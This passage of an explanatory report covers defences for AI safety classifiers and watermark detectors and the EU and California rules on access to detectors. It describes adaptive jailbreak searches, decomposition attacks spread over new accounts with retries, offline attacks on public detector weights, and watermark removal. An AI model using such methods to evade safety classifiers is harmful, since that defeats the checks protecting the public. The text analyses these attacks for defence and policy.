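Sabolić and colleagues adapted this design to stop automated searches for jailbreaks. Their version cut the success rate of the search method that the AI Security Institute had used against chatbot classifiers from 77% to 0%, and that of another method from 80% to 9%. But attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time, and attackers could also make it block more innocent users. Even without an attack, it blocked 3.5% of honest queries, ten times as many as the stateless classifier. The prototype was built from general-purpose models, so a company that trained its own classifiers might do better.

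In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what any such monitor can achieve when it cannot tell which accounts belong to the same person. They considered harmful tasks that an attacker can split into requests honest users also make. If honest users keep returning in recognisable groups while attackers use new accounts, the service can treat new accounts with more suspicion, but it loses this advantage once attackers can retry and learn from refusals.

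A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a task takes four requests, about the average in their tests, and honest users make the same requests. If the service may refuse only 1% of the honest requests, it can refuse only 1% of the malicious ones. All four then get through 96% of the time (0.99⁴). If the attacker can retry each refused request once, and the second decision is independent of the first, the success rate rises to 99.96%.

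Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 matching honest requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many honest requests. The researchers conclude that the service needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as a reliable way to link accounts or a cost for opening new ones. Identity checks could provide this, but they reduce privacy and access.

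### Rapid response

Operators can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to repair the detector quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each protected by a version of Llama Guard. For each kind, they took one successful example, had a language model write 1,000 similar ones, and retrained the guard on these and on harmless queries.

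The retrained guard cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. The average success rate over both groups was 1.3% with the generated examples and 12% without them. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. But Peng and colleagues had prepared the modified versions in advance, so the test did not include attackers who studied the updated guard and searched again.

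Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) lost little accuracy on familiar prompts and needed only two updates to learn some simple jailbreaks, while Llama Guard needed four to six. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. It adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the guard handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

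Attackers can keep using an attack until the update arrives. At Sangfor, the process starts only after staff confirm a threat, so an unnoticed attack could continue for much longer than a day. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) looks for new jailbreak collections on a schedule the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. A collection that appears at a random time would wait three and a half days on average with weekly updates and about 15 days with monthly ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer needs a month to notice a problem and respond, but calls this figure an arbitrary stand-in.

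How much the delay matters depends on what attackers can do in that time. A few days of extra spam do little damage, but Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough if a single answer could cause serious harm. Rapid response works best when people try a new jailbreak on trivial requests first, because the operator can learn from those attempts. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret until it is needed, the operator has no earlier attempts to learn from.

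### When the weights are public

None of these measures works when an attacker runs the search on a downloaded copy of the detector, because the operator never sees the queries and has no account to close. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence stops working once an attacker has the model's weights.

The operator can still monitor the service that uses the detector, but may see only the finished attack, which could be a single message. Picking a detector at random from a family also loses much of its value if the whole family is public. The attacker cannot predict which detector will judge the message, but can privately test versions of it on all of them and submit only one that gets past most.

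Rapid response can still repair the service once an attack is known. But if the operator publishes the retrained weights, attackers can immediately start a new search on their own copies. Keeping the new weights private would make the other measures useful again, although attackers could still use the old version as a surrogate.

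## Who may query detectors, and who may read about their weaknesses?

Until recently, AI companies decided who could use their watermark detectors. Since 2 August 2026, the EU and California have required AI providers to give outsiders a way to check content for marks. Neither law gives anyone the right to query a safety classifier. Whether a detector's weaknesses are published still depends mostly on contracts and professional custom.

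### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

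In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) states that a provider breaks the law if it watermarks its output but gives people no means of detecting the watermark. Anyone who may be exposed to the content must have access to detection, and the result must be readable by humans. However, the provider does not have to warn people unprompted. The Act requires providers to give people this information by "first exposure", which the Commission interprets as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens the detection tool.

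In the guidelines, the European Commission explains to authorities and companies how it interprets the law, without adding to the law. The Commission approved the content of the draft and left formal adoption until the translations were ready.

Two of the Commission's aims for detectors conflict. It wants them to be robust, which it defines to include resistance to adversarial attacks. But it also wants any third party to be able to implement them and, ideally, run them on their own device, where attackers could query them unseen and without limit.

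This does no harm for signed metadata (a digitally signed label attached to a file), because the key that checks a signature cannot make a new one. But in tests by Gesny and Giboulot, attackers with full knowledge of two modern image watermarks could remove them with changes smaller than most image files can store.

For now, providers may use their own detectors. The Commission wants to end this arrangement once there is a secure, private shared standard that can run locally, but it does not require providers to use technology that does not exist yet. Since Milis and colleagues found no cryptographic text watermark that is robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once, the arrangement could last for years, at least for text.

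### What signatories of the EU Code promise

The Act does not specify how a detector should work, who may use it or how often. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues filled in many of these details in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission's AI Office had appointed these six independent experts, and the Commission published their final text on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, found the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July.

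Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission explains that a company that signs can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not must show the authorities that its own measures are adequate. Following the Code is still not conclusive proof of compliance. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Midjourney and xAI were not on the list, but not signing does not exempt a company from Article 50.

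Signatories must offer detection for free. They can publish a specification that others can use to build a detector, distribute software, or run an online service. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send unusually many requests if its detector is expensive to run.

The Code's rules on access depend on the kind of content and detector:

| Situation | Who must have access |
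|---|---|
| The public may encounter the content | The general public |
| Safeguards keep the content within a limited group, such as a company's staff | The members of that group |
| The detector looks for watermarks in free-form text | At least verified experts with a legitimate need |
| The provider chooses to offer a forensic detector, which needs no watermark | At least verified experts with a legitimate need |

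Free-form text is plain text that someone can copy and paste, unlike text in a PDF or Word file, which can also carry signed metadata. The verified experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil-society organisations.

Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for free-form text, allowing providers to restrict access to these detectors because they may give misleading or low-confidence results. The restriction must end once more reliable detectors have become the state of the art, though the Code sets no date. A provider whose text detector had become reliable therefore could not use this exception to keep it private just because public queries might help attackers.

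A separate clause, Sub-measure 2.1.3(h), requires the provider to follow cybersecurity best practices to protect access to a detector if "uncontrolled access" could compromise the marks or the detector itself. The clause does not list these practices, but another measure encourages rate limits. The clause most naturally means that a provider may control how people use its detector, for example by limiting queries or requiring an account, but may not use the clause to shut out the public altogether.

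Signatories must exempt regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil-society groups from rate limits and give them free access. This lets a newsroom check thousands of pictures during an election, but it also makes the newsroom's account especially valuable to steal. Leibowicz and colleagues imagined this danger in a scenario where a reporter's password is stolen. The provider can still vet these users and suspend an account that appears to be misused.

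### Scores, certificates and stored queries

A detector that returns only verdicts can satisfy the Code, which requires results to be easy to understand and, where feasible, to indicate whether they rest on metadata, a watermark or another method. Providers may add details, such as which parts of a file AI has changed. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest reserving detailed results for expert users to avoid confusing the public. This restriction would also keep the most useful information from forgers, who gained far more from token scores than from verdicts in tests by Milis and colleagues.

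Signatories must measure their detectors' error rates on content of different lengths and kinds, but the Code does not expressly require them to publish the results. A teacher may therefore be able to check an essay with a detector without knowing how reliable it is.

Users can also ask for a digitally signed record of a result, with the time and a code that identifies the content. Someone could use this record to prove what the detector reported, but a forger could also present a genuine record for a text with a forged watermark.

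The Code's privacy rules limit stateful detectors, a defence against automated search that relies on stored queries. Signatories must delete submitted content as soon as the check ends, and may keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. A short fingerprint of each file might be acceptable, since Bontcheva and colleagues specifically forbid keeping a verbatim copy.

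The time limit on the query history matters because an attacker can wait for old queries to expire. An attack that would take one account more than a year against the 100-hour history considered by Chen and colleagues would take about 97 days against a 24-hour history.

### One detector for many watermarks

Someone who wants to know whether AI made a picture usually doesn't know which company's model to suspect. The news-standards body IPTC (2026) notes that a person checking for watermarks currently has to try each system in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together in at least one of these ways:

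- A standard interface sends each query to the relevant detectors and lets shared tools interpret the results.
- A publicly readable "signpost" in the content indicates which detector to use.
- A group of providers runs a shared detector that other signatories can join.
- The provider uses another method that works about as well.

Each option creates a security problem. A signpost saves honest users time, but it also shows an attacker which watermark to remove, and a forger could add a false signpost. With a shared interface, an attacker can test a file against several companies' detectors at once. If each company limits only the queries it receives directly, an attacker could use the shared interface to avoid the limit. The Code requires safeguards against misuse and prohibits solutions that weaken the other watermarks in the content, but it leaves the design to the companies.

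Replacing a detector is also harder than fixing most software, because the new detector must still recognise content that the provider marked earlier. If a company stops offering detection, for example because it closes, it has to give its detector to the authorities in confidence so that they can check old content.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law, originally Senate Bill 942, became operative on the same day as Article 50. It covers companies whose generative AI systems are available in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies must offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system created or altered an image, video or audio recording, but the law does not cover text. The tool must accept uploads or links and have a programming interface so that other software can use it without the company's website.

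A company may place reasonable limits on access to prevent or respond to "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of its generative AI system. This gives a company less freedom than a general security exception would, because the risk must be demonstrable. But the wording refers to the AI system, not to the detector. A company could argue that a watermark is part of the system, while a critic could reply that removing a watermark from a finished picture doesn't harm the system.

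| | EU: Article 50 and the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Price | Free, with a narrow exception for smaller providers | Free |
| Programming interface | One of several options | Required |
| Limits on public access | Temporary for text watermarks; security controls on other detectors | Reasonable limits against demonstrable risks |
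| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |

The Act also restricts the personal information that companies may collect from people who use the tool. That protects a journalist checking a sensitive recording, but makes it harder to tell one persistent attacker from many ordinary visitors. The speech-synthesis company Speechify, which cites the Act in its documentation, offers a detector that requires no login. The detector returns only a verdict, and Speechify limits requests both from each network address and in total across all users.

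Companies must collect feedback on how well their tools work and use it when they try to improve them. This lets users report errors, but it is not a procedure for handling security flaws. Assembly Bill 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, postponed the law's start from January to August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

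### Who can use the detectors now?

Google first offered its SynthID Detector website to selected testers in May 2025, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. It announced a public version on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The public version checks images, video and audio, whereas the 2025 version also accepted text (Google, *SynthID Detector*). The public version recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*).

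Users of Google's SynthID Detector have to sign in, and the site has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). It deletes uploads after the check but keeps a fingerprint of each file for 24 hours. The result is either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", but for video and audio the site also shows which segments carry the watermark. An attacker could use this detail to find which parts of a recording they still need to alter.

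OpenAI has a similar public website, where anyone can upload one image, audio file or PDF at a time. OpenAI says the site looks for SynthID watermarks and signed metadata. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that developers can also check images and audio through a programming interface, but have to apply for access to check text.

Anthropic mostly produces text, and its text watermark detector is still in private preview. The kinds of organisations listed in the Code can apply for access, as can selected companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Anyone can use its free checker for signed metadata in files.

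| Company | Images, video and audio | Watermarked text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Public website with sign-in and daily limits; no bulk checks | Not accepted by the public website |
| OpenAI | Public website and programming interface for images and audio | By application |
| Anthropic | Public checker for signed metadata in files | Private preview for eligible organisations |
| Speechify | Public audio detector without login; limits per network address | Not applicable |

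Under these arrangements, a university can apply to check an essay for Claude's watermark, but a student worried about a false accusation generally cannot. The European Commission exempts grammar correction and minor polishing from the marking rule, but Anthropic warns that proofread text can still carry the mark.

Google handles text differently for developers who want to watermark their own models' output, publishing the code for its text watermark along with a detector. Each developer can choose their own keys, so publishing the code does not reveal them. Google says the detector can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". The "uncertain" result is useful for short or heavily edited text, where a firm verdict would overstate the evidence.

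### Do the access limits match the risks?

Companies have opened their image and audio detectors and restricted their text detectors. This follows the law closely, since California's law doesn't cover text and the Code allows temporary limits on text detectors, but it fits the security evidence less well.

Access to a detector's verdicts helped attackers only slightly against text watermarks in tests by Milis and colleagues, but it made image watermarks easier to remove in tests by Gesny and Giboulot. Neither team tested the detectors that are now public, so the comparison is indirect. It still suggests that the best reason to restrict access to a text detector is the harm its errors can cause, rather than the help it gives attackers.

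Daily limits can slow a search. In the Gemini app, users get about 10 image checks in any 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. At that rate, one account would need 200 days to make the 2,000 queries in Gesny and Giboulot's tests, though an attacker with more accounts could finish sooner.

The restrictions also came too late to prevent all experiments. Even before Google opened its website to everyone, people could check images by uploading them to Gemini, and according to the European Broadcasting Union's guide for journalists, internet users had built tools they said could remove SynthID watermarks. Since several companies now use SynthID, a weakness in it could affect all of them.

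Wider access also increases the number of mistakes, even if the error rate is low. Rijo reports that, according to Google, people make a million verification requests a day. Google has not published the false positive rate of its public detector. If it were 0.1%, the rate used in a published test of a SynthID variant, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms. On its website, Google advises users to gather other evidence before making a decision.

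### Telling the developer first

A researcher who finds a way past a detector has to decide whom to tell, and when. Cybersecurity researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately, giving the developer time to fix it and then publishing. A deadline keeps the developer from delaying publication indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it told Anthropic and OpenAI about its automated search before publishing.

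A disclosure deadline works best when the developer can fix the flaw in time, but some weaknesses of detectors have no such fix. No software update will stop people from paraphrasing a text, and a company that improves its watermark cannot add the new version to articles that others have already published. Waiting 90 days to report such a weakness mainly prolongs users' trust in the detector.

Researchers may also not know which developer to tell about a flaw. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, and a flaw in an open-weight guard affects every company that installed it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues therefore proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

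The EU Code covers a small part of this. Signatories must monitor substantiated shortcomings that outsiders report and act to correct them. They may also hire independent experts to attack their detectors. But the Code sets no deadline for repairs, does not guarantee researchers legal protection and does not require companies to publish the reports. Signatories could use their task force to share warnings about common flaws, since Bontcheva and colleagues want it to support joint testing and the exchange of good practice.

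### Bounties with confidentiality terms

Companies also pay people to find flaws, often on the condition that they keep quiet. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI chose the participants from applicants and invited experts. A non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

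The case for confidentiality is strong when a successful prompt might help someone make a weapon. The company gets a chance to repair the flaw, and the finder gets paid for work they might otherwise have sold or posted online. But a confidentiality agreement can keep the finder from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. And if only the company knows how many people tried and how many succeeded, outsiders cannot judge its claims about safety.

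A company can keep the prompts secret and still publish the results, as Anthropic did with the hours, flaws and grading methods from its classifier tests. A bounty agreement could guarantee such reporting in advance, so that publication doesn't depend on whether the company likes the results.

### Managed access to a screening study

Some research is hard to check without data that could also help an attacker. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tried to solve this problem for the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Their October 2025 paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reported that AI-assisted protein design could expose gaps in such screening. They worked entirely on computers, without making the proteins.

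The researchers told the developers of the screening software about the problem before publishing and worked with them on updates, which improved detection but did not make it perfect. The published paper describes the problem and the results. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the sensitive data and code.

Researchers who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by how much harm it could do, so someone who needs only the less sensitive data does not receive everything. Approved users sign an agreement that limits how they can use and share it. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS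 cannot continue.

Having an independent organisation approve access lets qualified outsiders check the work without giving everyone the means to repeat it. It also means that the companies whose products the study tested don't decide who gets access. But the organisation needs money and expert reviewers for as long as the material remains sensitive, and a capable researcher without a recognised employer may have trouble getting approval. The organisation also can't recall a file after an approved user has leaked it.

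The model suits fields where relatively few people need the data and the possible harm is severe. It would be excessive for most studies of text watermarks, because thousands of students and developers may want to repeat a test and the usual harm is an undetected AI-written essay or a false attribution.

### Should researchers release their test code?

The best argument for releasing code is that developers often overestimate their defences, as adaptive re-tests have repeatedly shown. With working code, other researchers can check whether a reported failure is real, test a repaired version and compare several detectors under the same conditions. Small companies benefit most because they are least able to build these tests themselves.

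Publishing attack code also makes negative results more credible. If a company reports that an attack failed against its detector, outsiders can use the code to check whether the attack was strong enough to be a meaningful test.

The argument against releasing working code is that it lets a beginner run what an expert discovered. The UK AI Security Institute's search took another expert weeks to reproduce, so publishing the result without code left a real obstacle in place, at least for a while. That delay is more useful if the developer can repair the detector in the meantime.

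Withholding code gives much less protection when the technique is already public, as parts of some of FAR.AI's successful attacks were. Withholding those parts would inconvenience defenders and keep little from attackers.

Researchers can also release only some of their code. Code that runs a detector, measures its error rates and scores the results is useful to defenders and reveals little about how to beat the detector. Code that generates successful attacks can go first to the affected developers and vetted researchers, then to everyone else after the flaw is repaired. If nobody can repair the flaw, the decision to publish depends more on the possible harm. A test showing how easily paraphrasing removes a text watermark helps people avoid relying on the watermark too much. Publishing a working program that evades a weapons classifier could do serious damage before anyone found a better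 defence.

European rules may also affect these decisions. Signatories of the Code may not market or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks, though this rule does not bind independent developers who have not signed. Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing signed metadata, with exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. A signatory that wanted to publish software for testing its own watermark would have a good argument that the software's purpose was measurement, but the Code does not say how authorities should treat a program that can both test a watermark and remove it.
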